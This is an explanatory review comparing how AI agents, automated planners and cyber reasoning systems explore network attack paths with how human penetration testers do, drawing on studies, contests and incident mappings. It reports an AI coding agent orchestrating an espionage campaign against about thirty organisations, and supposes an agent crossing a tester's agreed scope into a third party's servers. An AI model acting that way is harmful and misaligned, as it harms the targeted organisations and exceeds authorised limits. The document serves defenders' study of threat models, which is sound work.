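# Do AI agents explore attack paths differently from human hackers?

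## What an attack path is, and what exploring one differently would mean

An attack path is the sequence of steps an attacker takes to get from a starting position to a goal in a computer system. The starting position may be just an internet connection, and the goal may be a payroll file, a customer database or control of every machine in a company. For most of the history of computer intrusion, a person chose the steps and used software to carry them out. Programs now choose steps too, including large language models working with little supervision.

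Defenders care whether AI agents take the same routes as people because they plan around how they expect attackers to behave. A threat model is a defender's written account of who may attack, by what routes, with what resources and with what effect. If AI agents choose routes differently, a threat model written for human attackers will be wrong in some parts, and defenders need to know which parts.

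### A small office network

Suppose an office has six machines, and an attacker wants one of them, the payroll database. The other five are a web server that hosts the company's public site, a salesperson's laptop, the IT administrator's laptop, a file server that holds shared folders, and a login server that checks everyone's passwords and controls which account may open what.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, which means finding out what machines, services and accounts exist before trying to break in. From outside, the attacker can see only the web server and a few staff email addresses. Suppose the salesperson then types a password into a fake login page and the attacker gets control of the staff laptop. That laptop is the foothold, the first machine or account in the target system that the attacker controls. The attacker does reconnaissance again from inside and finds the file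 server and the administrator's laptop. Moving from the staff laptop to either of them is lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine or account to others in the same organisation.

Three routes lead to the payroll database:

- Staff laptop, file server, payroll database. Somebody left the database password in a shared folder.
- Staff laptop, administrator's laptop, login server, payroll database. Whoever controls the login server can open anything.
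- Web server, file server, payroll database. The web server has an old flaw that nobody fixed, and it stores its backups on the file server, next to the stray password.

The defender has to worry about all three of these, even though the attacker needs only one. Failed attempts leave traces, so the defender can also learn from them.

Real networks are bigger. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated small-business network built for experiments on human attackers. It had 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the only complete path to the deepest targets. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested people and agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Nobody tries everything on a network that size, so the outcome depends a lot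 on what an attacker tries first.

### How people usually go about it

Tradecraft means the habits, tools and procedures of skilled human attackers. Criminals rarely describe theirs, so much of the public evidence comes from penetration testers, who are authorised to try to break into systems to find and report their weaknesses. Happe and Cito (2023), in *Understanding Hackers' Work*, interviewed twelve testers, mostly from Central Europe, with a median of eight years in the field.

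Inside a company's network, the testers tend to start with quiet techniques and move to louder ones. At first they have only a network connection, and they look for exposed passwords and shared folders that anyone can open. Once they have an ordinary employee's account, either captured or provided by the client, they look for more accounts and machines. Once they have administrator rights on one machine, they move from machine to machine until they reach an account that controls the whole network. In the office example, this order favours the file server, since reading a shared folder makes less noise than attacking the administrator's laptop. The testers considered many automated attacks too loud or too unstable for the early phases.

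The twelve testers' tools overlap heavily. All of them used ready-made software, and only three also wrote their own tools. Eight named the same commercial vulnerability scanner, and seven named the same free network scanner. Their first guesses come from experience. One tester goes for the weaknesses that "jump out immediately", another for ones "I have seen and exploited before". They also consider effort, so they rarely consider some options at all. "You don't hunt for 0-days during an Active Directory assignment", one of them said. A 0-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's accounts. Looking for an unknown flaw in the login server takes much more work than using a badly configured account, which will probably be enough.

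Limited time explains much of this. In Happe and Cito's interviews, a vulnerability assessment took one person two to four days, and an internal network test took one or two people seven to ten days. Only red-teaming, in which a team tries to reach a set objective without the defenders noticing, lasted thirty days or more and involved three or four people. Attention is also limited, and one tester reported losing motivation after three or four days on a web application.

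Whether people stop at the first route that works depends on what they are after. Two interviewees said that the keys to the whole network often turn up in the first phase. The testers then make a note of it and go on attacking until the agreed time is up, because the client wants a list of weaknesses. A red team has an objective and little interest in coverage, and an intruder who wants the payroll database presumably has even less. Beltz and colleagues describe human attackers as satisficing, which means settling for an option that is good enough, where conventional defences assume an attacker who finds the best one. (Their experiments tried to exploit particular biases, such as reluctance to abandon a failing line of attack.)

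Twelve testers don't represent all the world's attackers. Happe and Cito argue, from earlier analyses of the ransomware group Conti, that what such gangs do is a subset of what red teams do. That seems plausible for techniques but less so for pace and caution, because a criminal has no agreed deadline and no client to call when something breaks. Happe and Cito also question expert intuition, because testers look more in places where they have already found flaws and may miss many others.

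### How ATT&CK records attacks, and why it leans towards people

Defenders share a public catalogue of attacker goals and techniques called ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE compiles from observed intrusions. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) explains its levels. A tactic is a short-term goal, such as lateral movement. A technique is a means to that goal, such as logging in to another machine through a remote-access service. A procedure is the specific way an attacker carried out a technique. The first public version, in 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Version 20, dated 13 October in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics for enterprise networks alone.

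An analyst writing up the office break-in would list the fake login page, the search through shared folders, the password in a file and the use of a valid account. This list includes the techniques but can easily lose their order, and it leaves out the routes the attacker considered and dropped.

The lean towards human behaviour comes from how MITRE selects entries. According to Strom and colleagues, the content is "largely drawn from publicly reported incidents", with some published research by offensive testers, who are also people. MITRE mostly leaves out theoretical techniques that are unlikely to turn up in practice because they are hard to use or gain the attacker little. But difficulty depends on the attacker, and a step that takes a person three tedious days may take an agent a few minutes. That step will probably not appear in the incident record until an attacker has used it, a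 defender has noticed and someone has published a report.

Reporting skews the catalogue further. Most incidents that defenders discover never become public, and there are fewer reports of persistent groups attacking Linux and Mac systems than Windows. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which analyses sightings of ATT&CK techniques, warns that data from security vendors has its own biases. These limits mattered little for the original purpose, which was to measure how well defenders detect documented behaviour, but they become a problem if a defender treats the catalogue as a list of everything an attacker could do, which Strom and colleagues expressly say it is not.

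The catalogue has begun to include AI attackers. Version 20 added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and several AI-related techniques. An earlier entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, covers an espionage campaign of September 2025 in which, according to MITRE, human operators used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. The entry gives the agent's acts ordinary technique numbers. For example, the agent's search through a database for privileged users is listed as account discovery, as a person's would be. This is a sensible way to catalogue attacks, but an analyst who must choose among existing labels will tend to conclude that the agent used existing techniques.

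### Four kinds of attacker

The human attacker is the baseline, though rarely an unaided one, as the testers' scanners show.

A planner is a program that searches a formal model of a network for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Given the six office machines, their connections and their known weaknesses, it can return a route, in some cases provably the shortest, without accessing the machines themselves. It can only use what the model contains, so if nobody entered the stray password, it will miss the two routes that depend on it.

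A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds, proves and repairs software flaws without human help. In the office it would work on the program behind the website, and it might find a flaw there that nobody knew about. It would not search the shared folder or test whether the salesperson could be tricked.

An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions, runs tools and reads the results in a loop. It can open the shared folder, recognise that one of the files looks like a password list and change its plan. The software around the model, called the harness (or often "scaffold"), supplies its tools, instructions, memory and control loop. Much of what looks like a model's style of attack may come from the harness. ARTEMIS, the harness that Lin and colleagues built, has a supervisor that assigns tasks to several sub-agents at once and a separate module that checks their findings.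 The same model in a simpler loop might try one thing at a time. Intruders don't have to build their own harness. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes machine-speed intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar agent frameworks made for penetration testing.

In practice, these kinds of attackers overlap. An agent may call a planner, and in most recorded intrusions by agents, a person chose the targets.

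### Five senses of "different"

The claim that agents explore attack paths differently could mean any of five things, and readers can easily mistake evidence for one as evidence for another.

- The techniques used. Getting into the login server through a weakness that nobody has recorded is a different technique from using a password out of a shared folder. This sense matters most for alarms that look for specific known actions.
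- The order and breadth of search. One attacker opens the shared folder, finds the password and follows it up. Another lists every account on every reachable machine before going anywhere. They may end up on the same path, but listing everything leaves many more traces along the way.
- The speed and number of parallel attempts. An attacker could try all three routes at once and reach the payroll database before the administrator has read the first alert. Each step might be entirely familiar.
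- The variety of routes across attempts. Suppose fifty people attack the office separately, and then one agent attacks it fifty times from a fresh start. If every run of the agent depends on the stray password, deleting that file stops all fifty. Variety belongs to a set of attempts, so a single intrusion cannot reveal it.
- The boundary the attacker respects. A tester's contract might cover the six office machines and exclude the outside firm that prints the payslips, whose servers are one connection away. A professional stops there. A criminal may stop too, for fear of attention. What stops an agent is some combination of its training, its instructions and the technical limits around it.

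An attacker can be unusual in one of these and ordinary in the rest, as the espionage campaign of September 2025 shows. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) mapped the activity of 832 accounts onto version 18 of ATT&CK. Anthropic had banned these accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The median account used 16 techniques. The espionage group used 30, across 13 tactics, which was level with dozens of accounts that the study rated as medium risk, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Yet the group got the maximum risk score of 100. It stood out for its orchestration, in which the agent chained reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data theft together and made many of the decisions about what to do next. ATT&CK had no identifier for such orchestration at the time. Technique counts did not separate people by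 skill very well either. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled actors averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20.

This case is limited evidence, partly because Anthropic devised the risk score. The people in the comparison group also used Claude, so the study does not compare an agent with unaided humans. Two attackers can also use the same number of techniques without using the same ones. Still, a defender who only counted techniques would have ranked the most autonomous operation in the set near the middle.

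The reverse can also happen. An agent might work through the office one machine at a time, at a human pace and with common tools, and then continue into the payslip printer's servers. Its techniques, search order and speed would match a human tester's, but the tester would not have entered those servers.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Simulations show which routes a search finds and in what order, but only within the model. Contests measure skill and speed. They include capture-the-flag events (CTFs), where competitors prove they solved a challenge by finding a hidden string, though Lin and colleagues note that CTFs often lack operational realism. Controlled comparisons put people and agents on the same targets, usually in small numbers. Experiments with decoys or honeypots, fake systems or resources that reveal or delay attackers who touch them, show what draws an attacker in.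 These experiments often take place on a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack and defence exercises, where the attacker may behave differently than on a live network. Records of real intrusions include only those that somebody caught and made public. Detection tests show whether particular alarms catch particular attacks, but reveal little about what an attacker would choose to do elsewhere.

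## What automated planners find in models of networks

The attack paths a planner returns depend on its description of the network and on what it is asked to maximise or minimise. This makes planners a convenient first comparison with people, since a reader can trace each of a planner's choices to a rule or a number.

### Turning a network into a search problem

In the six-machine office, the description starts with a state, which is a list of what is true at one moment. The attacker controls the salesperson's laptop, the laptop can reach the file server, and a shared folder there holds the database password. The description also lists actions, each with preconditions, which must be true before the attacker can take it, and effects, which become true afterwards. Reading the shared folder requires control of a machine that can reach the file server, and it gives the attacker the database password.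 Logging in to the payroll database requires that password and a connection to the database. The goal is control of the payroll database, which the attacker can achieve with these two actions.

Researchers often write such descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One part of a PDDL description defines the available kinds of action, and another gives the starting facts and the goal (*CVE2AP*, 2026).

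Network size is the main difficulty. If the attacker either controls each machine or doesn't, a network of six machines has 64 possible states and one of forty has about a trillion. Early attack graphs, which map the ways an attacker could get from one state to another, mostly covered fewer than 20 machines. *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) introduced a tool of the same name that avoids most of this growth by assuming that an attacker never loses access once they have it. The graph then needs an entry for each fact and each attack step, rather than one for each state of the whole network. The tool works backwards from the goal to the facts that would make it reachable, and lists every path. Ou and colleagues report that the analysis takes seconds for thousands of machines once the data has been collected.

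Classical planners assume that every action has a known result, and they save work by searching for one good route without mapping every possible one. In *Attack Planning in the Real World*, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) connected two of these planners to Core Impact, a commercial penetration-testing tool. The tool had almost 300 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) for attacking one machine from another. Each exploit needed a separate action for every operating system it worked on, which made about 1,800 actions. In one example, the plan used five exploits and passed through four intermediate machines. Core Impact could then carry out such plans on the target network. However, the planner needed the results of reconnaissance in advance, and a plan failed if any of its steps failed.

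Lucangeli Obes and colleagues set the planner to minimise total running time. PDDL would also have let them include the risk of detection, but because they counted only time, a fast, loud attack scores better than a slow, quiet one. The human testers in Happe and Cito's interviews started quietly, so this planner would probably have differed from them at the first step because of a setting its designers chose.

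### Two routes to the same machine

Suppose route A has three steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and route B has one step that succeeds 60% of the time. All three steps of A have to work, so its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. A planner that maximises the chance of success takes A.

If the defender adds monitoring that catches each step 10% of the time, a planner that maximises the chance of arriving unobserved switches from A to B. Each step of A works and escapes notice 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so the chance of completing all three unobserved is about 53%. For B, which has one step, the chance is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The switch happens once the monitoring catches a little over 9% of steps. B would look like an odd choice to an observer who didn't know about the monitoring, because it fails so often. If nobody enters the monitoring into the model, the planner will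 keep returning A.

Time can also change the ranking. Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes (2013), in *An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios*, considered an attacker who tries options one at a time until one works. If the options succeed or fail independently, their order affects the expected time but not the overall chance of success. The fastest order on average ranks the options by expected time divided by probability of success, from smallest to largest.

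This example again leaves out the monitoring. Each step of A takes ten minutes, and B's only step takes twenty. The attacker abandons A as soon as a step fails, so A takes 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 = 27.1 minutes on average. Dividing that by A's chance of success, 0.729, gives about 37. For B, 20 divided by 0.6 gives about 33, so B should come first. Trying B and then A takes 30.8 minutes on average, against 32.5 for A and then B, and the attacker gets in 89% of the time in either order.

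Sarraute and colleagues list several other things a planner could try to minimise, including network traffic, alerts, how easily a defender could trace the attack, and the use of 0-days. They write that an attacker normally wants to save 0-days until other methods have failed, which fits the tester who didn't look for them on an ordinary job. In their own experiments they minimised time, because penetration tests have a deadline, and their program handled networks of up to 1,000 machines. Its main simplification was to assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, whereas in the office one company-wide password change could break several steps at once.

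When a planner returns a route that looks strange to a security expert, the first things to check are the action costs and probabilities in its model. Experts may have overlooked the route, or the model may omit monitoring that would detect an attacker using it.

### Planning without a full map

A real attacker usually doesn't know which machines have which flaws. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2011), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, represented this uncertainty with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The attacker starts with a probability for each possible state of the network and revises these probabilities after each observation. Scans, like attacks, are actions with a penalty and a possible benefit, and the planner can mix the two.

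For example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the office web server has the old flaw. An attack on it takes 20 minutes and works only if the flaw is there, while a reliable scan takes two minutes. Scanning first and attacking only if the flaw is present takes 2 + 0.3 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, compared with 20 minutes for attacking blind, and the chance of getting in is 30% either way. If the chance of the flaw were 95%, scanning first would take 21 minutes on average, so the attacker should skip the scan. Thorough reconnaissance can therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty when scans are quick, and doesn't by itself show whether the attacker is a machine or a person.

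Solving a POMDP produces a policy, a rule for what to do after each possible observation. Finding a good policy takes a lot of computation, and the method did not scale to medium-sized or large networks. For that reason, Sarraute and colleagues dropped it in their work on optimal paths and gave each action a simple success probability instead.

Many researchers now use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error in a simulator. After each action, the program receives an observation and a reward, such as points for each machine captured minus a small deduction for each action. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that have led to higher rewards. The reward plays the same role as running time did for the classical planner. If the simulator doesn't penalize noise, the program has no incentive to learn to be quiet.

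### Why learned routes fail on other networks

A policy that works in a simulator often fails elsewhere. Saika, Du and Piplai explain in *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (2026) that the policy fits the layout, services and flaws of the network on which it was trained, and does much worse when these change. The simulator's actions are also abstract. "Exploit this machine" may be a single choice in training, but on a real network it requires a series of commands, any of which can go wrong.

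*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) divides the gap into two parts: how faithfully the simulation reproduces the network, its users and its attackers, and how well the designers have modelled the task. The paper covers defending programs, but attacking programs have the same problem. A program can learn accidental features of a simulator and then behave poorly and unpredictably in the real world. For instance, if the simulator always listed the valuable database last, a program could learn to attack the last machine on the list.

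*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) found that most work with such simulators tested its programs only in the simulator. The study trained defending agents in simulation and then ran them on live virtual machines, using software to translate events and actions between the two. This is an improvement, although the study used only one network.

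Saika and colleagues tested how well an attack policy trained in one simulator works in another without retraining. Their best policy won 99.1% of the time in the first simulator and 47.4% in a second, fairly similar one, even with a hand-written translation of observations and actions. In the second simulator, random actions won 0.2% of the time, and a policy without a proper translation won 13.5%. They then added a learned component meant to make the two simulators' observations look alike. The new policy won 60.5% of the time in the first simulator and 45.2% in the second. The gap shrank because the policy got worse in the first simulator, and it did no better than before in the second, although they present the smaller gap as evidence of better transfer.

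The learned component mattered more in a third simulator that was less like the first. With only the hand-written translation, the policy took no action and won none of 20 attempts, because the same entry in its input meant different things in the two simulators. With the learned component it won all 20, though all were on one chain-shaped network. Saika and colleagues also compared transferred and native policies on virtual machines and found that they behaved similarly, but left full tests there to future work.

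Other researchers have tried to stop programs from memorising a network. In *NASimJax* (2026), each training attempt takes place on a network drawn from a configurable range, so a policy must work on many layouts. Language models can also supply some of what a planner's description lacks. A classical planner assumes a fixed target and complete information about it, so *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) keeps the explicit plan but uses a language model to work out what each action achieved. In *CVE2AP*, language models write the attack paths in PDDL. These hybrids should suffer less from missing facts, but they make a planner's choices harder to trace because some of the information it uses is now a language model's guesses.

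### Predicted routes and the routes people took

The most direct test of a planner's attack paths against human attackers is fairly old. In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) gave MulVAL the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner and the layout of eight fictitious organisations with 199 machines. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked these networks for 48 hours in November 2012, using only public tools and known exploits. MulVAL listed 495,360 paths, and the teams took full control of 40 machines.

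The human teams took over 34 of the 119 machines (29%) that MulVAL had marked as impossible to take over completely, compared with six of the 80 (8%) it had marked as possible.

Most of this came from incomplete scan data and a faulty rule in MulVAL. On all 34 machines, the scanner had missed the flaw that the teams used. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL still marked 27 of the machines as impossible to control fully, because its rules treated an attack from another machine as giving only limited access. With that corrected too, MulVAL marked all 40 machines that the teams took as possible to take. But if any level of access counted as a success, it also marked the great majority of the machines that the teams never took, which gives a defender little help in deciding what to fix.

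On the 74 "possible" machines they failed to compromise, the teams rarely tried a reliable exploit from one of MulVAL's paths. They typically guessed passwords, emailed malware and attacked web applications instead. They might have compromised some of those machines with more time. The networks were unusually vulnerable, and the simulated staff opened every attachment, so the exact percentages probably don't carry over to a modern company. The causes of error still matter, because any planner that relies on a scanner will also miss anything the scanner leaves out.

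Better coverage of actions can make an automated attacker far more effective. In *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson (2026) ran four automated attack tools on a 56-machine cyber range, in 283 tests of six hours each. Every test began with a foothold. Lore, a tool from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, compromised 97% of the machines on average. Caldera, from MITRE, compromised 7%, and the other two compromised none. Holm and Helgeson work at the agency that built Lore, and they acknowledge that the range resembled networks on which Lore had run before. The machines also had no active defences.

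Lore took much the same approach from all four starting points. It mapped the network, exploited flaws in some Linux machines, collected and cracked passwords, and used them to log in elsewhere. A human tester would recognise this sequence. Lore uses rules to determine which actions are possible and machine learning to rank them, and Holm and Helgeson concluded that the rules had a far greater effect than the machine learning.

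The weaker tools behaved more strangely. Infection Monkey took about 550 actions when it started on a Windows machine and about 130,000 when it started on a Linux one. The Linux machine was connected to an internal software network with room for 65,534 addresses, and the tool tried them all. In its Linux tests, Caldera started about 200 copies of its own agent on one machine and ran the same commands on each copy. This behaviour is unlike a person's, but it didn't get either tool further into the network.

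Defenders may not notice whether they face an automated or a human attacker. In *Evaluation of a Red Team Automation Tool in Live Cyber Defence Exercises*, Holm and Reuben (2024) had 72 security analysts deal with attacks by the tool, Lore, and by human teams. They tested ten hypotheses about differences in how the analysts perceived and handled the two, and found no significant difference. A study of this size can miss modest differences, so the result does not prove that the two were the same. Log files may still contain traces that distinguish attackers when analysts can't tell them apart. *AttackMate* (2026) presents a tool that leaves traces more like a human attacker's than standard attack-emulation tools do, which implies that at least some standard tools leave recognisably different traces.

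### AEGIS at Singapore's CIDeX exercise

In *AEGIS*, Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026) from the Singapore Armed Forces describe a system that searches for attack paths by running real exploits on an isolated training network instead of using a simulator. They used it on a network of 46 hosts for CIDeX 2025, a national exercise in defending critical infrastructure. Experts had taken up to 30 person-months to write two attack paths for such an exercise by hand, and AEGIS cut the work to days.

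AEGIS has full access to the network it attacks. It records the software on each host, looks up published flaws and exploit code, and uses a language model to suggest misconfigurations and ways to trick users. It then tests each exploit separately. Those that work become the possible moves in a Monte Carlo tree search, a method that divides its attempts between moves that look promising and moves it has seldom tried. When an exploit fails during the search, AEGIS rules it out from that position, goes back and tries something else. Each move takes 10 to 20 minutes, so AEGIS can make only a few attempts, while a simulator could run millions.

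Six defending teams each faced three scenarios over three days, two created by human experts and one by AEGIS. Participants did not know which was which. Of the 129 people who experienced an AEGIS scenario, 84 answered a questionnaire the next day, and Tung and colleagues analysed 75 of the responses. These gave 150 ratings of human scenarios and 75 of AEGIS ones. The questionnaire's twelve questions covered perceived learning, engagement, believability and challenge.

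Tung and colleagues decided that a gap of half a standard deviation would matter, then tested whether they could rule out one that large in either direction. This is a stricter test than failing to find a difference. They ruled out such a gap on all four dimensions (p < 0.001 for each), and the estimated gaps were below 0.05 standard deviations.

The routes differed much more than the ratings did. Tung and colleagues compared the two AEGIS scenarios with the two human ones, one imitating a persistent, well-resourced intruder and the other a criminal group.

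| | AEGIS scenario A | AEGIS scenario B | Human, persistent intruder | Human, criminal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts compromised | 3 | 4 | 11 | 28 |
| Attack phases covered, of 7 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Exploits of catalogued software flaws | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Other techniques | 4 | 5 | 14 | 10 |
| Longest chain of moves from the foothold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The criminal scenario used no catalogued flaws. The experts abused the ordinary workings of Active Directory, gained central control and then spread to many machines at once, so they compromised 28 hosts with a chain of only one move. AEGIS could not have found that route because its search moves to one host at a time, has no action for spreading to many, and depends heavily on databases of published flaws. It also doesn't set up ways to keep its access after a restart, which explains the missing phase.

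Trainees' ratings can't show whether the routes were equally good as attacks. The trainees saw only the traces an attack left and judged the exercise from memory, and they may learn as much from a short, simple path as from a long one. More than 40% of those who faced an AEGIS scenario are missing from the analysis, and there were only four scenarios, all in one exercise. People also helped AEGIS by playing the employees who opened malicious attachments and by giving some guidance on avoiding detection. Full access to the network probably helped even more, since two LLM agents that the team had earlier tried on the same network without that access never reached lateral movement.

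## What autonomous machines did in hacking contests

Planners and attack-emulation tools mostly combine already published flaws. Hacking contests test whether a machine can find flaws in unfamiliar programs, and some give machines and people the same problems.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

On 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, the first hacking tournament in which every player was a machine. Seven of the original 104 teams reached the final, where their cyber reasoning systems competed for more than eight hours without human help. According to DARPA (2016), the organisers had hidden bugs in custom software that nobody had analysed before. Each machine had to find flaws in these programs, prove them by attacking its opponents' copies, and repair its own copies without breaking them. Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh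 company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

The machines combined two ways of searching a program. Fuzzing runs the program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs, keeps those that reach new parts of the code, and alters them further. Each attempt takes little computation, but fuzzing gets stuck on checks for exact values. If part of a program runs only when four bytes of the input match a particular value, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of reaching it. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions that the program checks along a path, and solves them like equations, so it can work out the four bytes directly. It struggles when there are many paths, and thirty independent yes-or-no checks create about a billion. A system with both can use fuzzing for the parts that are easy to reach and symbolic execution where fuzzing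 stalls.

A person reading the same code usually starts from its purpose. In a shop's ordering program, they might wonder what happens if a customer orders minus three shirts. If the program pays out a refund, nothing crashes, and a machine that looks for crashes will miss the flaw. In *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, Vamosi interviewed people who had worked on Mayhem or played against it. One of them, Ned, said that a machine sometimes can't recognise a bug until a person has encoded the signals that indicate one.

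The machines also had to decide when to repair a program, and most of them did this badly. Davidson, in *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, sets out the scoring. (He was on the team behind Xandra, which came second.) In each round, a machine's score for each program was 100 × A × S × E:

- A, from 0 to 1, measured how well its copy of the program still worked.
- S was 2 if no opponent exploited that copy and 1 if any did.
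- E was 1 + n/6, where n was the number of opponents, out of six, whose copies the machine exploited.

Replacing a program brought a one-round penalty. Suppose the penalty wipes out the program's score for that round, the patch works perfectly, and the machine isn't exploiting anyone else's copy. If opponents exploit the unpatched program every round, it earns 100 points a round, against 200 once patched, so the machine recovers the points lost to the penalty after one more round. If they exploit it in one round out of ten, the unpatched program averages 190 points a round, and recovering the lost points takes 19 more rounds. If nobody ever exploits it, patching only loses points.

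By Davidson's figures, Mayhem gained 8,372 points by defending and Xandra gained 1,630. The other five machines each lost between about 10,400 and 24,700 points by defending, because they lost more on programs that no opponent exploited than they gained on the rest. Mayhem ranked only sixth of seven in both attack and security, but first in keeping its programs working. No people played that day, so we can't tell whether human teams would have patched less.

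### Mayhem at DEF CON

The next day, Mayhem competed against fourteen human teams in the capture-the-flag contest at DEF CON, a hacker convention. DARPA's programme manager, Mike Walker, had predicted that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking". Mayhem came last with 72,047 points, and the team just above it scored 73,368. The winners, the Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP), scored 113,555.

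The format was part of the reason. Tyler, PPP's captain, who had also worked on the Cyber Grand Challenge, told Vamosi that the machines' contest had something like a hundred programs, from easy to slightly hard, while DEF CON had a dozen or fewer, all very hard. A machine's ability to work on a hundred targets at once helps much less when there are only twelve.

The organisers also had to build a new version of the contest's infrastructure and had no real chance to test it with Mayhem. The new system's records of network traffic, from which teams learn a great deal about each other's attacks, had the sender and receiver reversed. The human players noticed and corrected for this, but Mayhem couldn't interpret the records until Alex Rebert, its team captain, spent much of a night fixing the problem. It then found a few more crashes. Ned said he still didn't know how Mayhem would have done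 if everything had been equal. Its last place is therefore poor evidence about its skill at finding flaws, though its failure to handle the reversed fields does show how rigid it was.

Mayhem did complete one attack that skilled human opponents had seen and judged too tedious. PPP had found a bug that let an attacker write a single zero in the wrong part of memory. They could use it to crash the program, but according to Tyler, turning the crash into control of the program looked "really annoying". Mayhem found a way to do it in several stages. Another PPP player, Eyre, remembered a teammate, George Hotz, struggling to exploit what was probably the same bug when Mayhem suddenly used it against them. The penetration testers in Happe and Cito's interviews also skipped options that would take too much work. The Mayhem example is only one anecdote.

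The human teams sometimes copied Mayhem's patches, which the contest made public. A patch from another human team might have contained a back door, but PPP knew how Mayhem worked and was confident that its patches wouldn't.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran a successor, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. The 2016 machines had attacked simplified programs on an artificial platform. The new contest used real open-source software and encouraged teams to build on large language models, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Zhang, Park and colleagues, several of whom were on that team, give the fullest account in *SoK* (2026). In the final, seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours, each with up to $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on past ones. The contest rewarded repair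 more than attack, with up to six points for a patch and up to two for proving that a flaw existed.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%) (DARPA, 2024). But Zhang and colleagues found that even the final's two highest-scoring teams got 16% and 21% of their patches wrong.

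DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, explains that a task is each successful proof, patch or other submission, and the seven teams often submitted the same flaws. He puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. That is about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw found, including the cost of patches.

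The systems also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA first counted 18, with 11 patched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, across ten projects, with 12 patched, and every finalist had found at least one. The projects' developers had missed most of these flaws, although they found and fixed one at around the same time. But no human team searched the same code with the same time and money, so the result doesn't show that people would have missed them.

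Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing on the planted flaws in a laboratory to see what language models had added. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only four of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs tend to be more complex in structure. The contest systems found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in tasks that gave the system a recent code change and asked what was wrong with it. A language model could read the change and write an input aimed at the suspicious part. Two teams also had a conventional tool for steering fuzzing towards chosen code, but in these tasks they found nothing that the other teams missed. Other flaws required an input in a strict format, such as a valid spreadsheet, or one that would still trigger the flaw after the program decompressed or decoded it. The models could often work out these requirements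 from the source code, and they usually wrote a short script to produce the input. Five teams passed the models' results, including failed attempts, to the fuzzers to build on.

So part of the search had become more like a person reading code, while mass random testing still ran alongside it. The models failed when an input had to pass through several cryptographic steps, because their errors accumulated. Zhang and colleagues credit the models mainly because most teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing, but they didn't test the systems with the models removed.

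Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, but the final scores are a poor guide to technique because most of the gaps between teams came from whether their systems kept running. One large program needed about a terabyte of disk space and probably stalled two of the strongest systems. Another system's central scheduler ran out of memory, and after that the system produced only repeated proofs of the same flaw, more than 1,200 in all. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

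### Language-model agents in human contests

Companies and researchers began entering LLM agents in ordinary CTFs in large numbers in 2025. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two contests held that March. In the first, AI vs. Humans, 158 teams solved at least one of the 20 challenges. Four of the seven agents solved 19, and the best agent finished 20th. The agents were about as fast as the top human teams, whose members attributed their speed to years of practice with the standard techniques.

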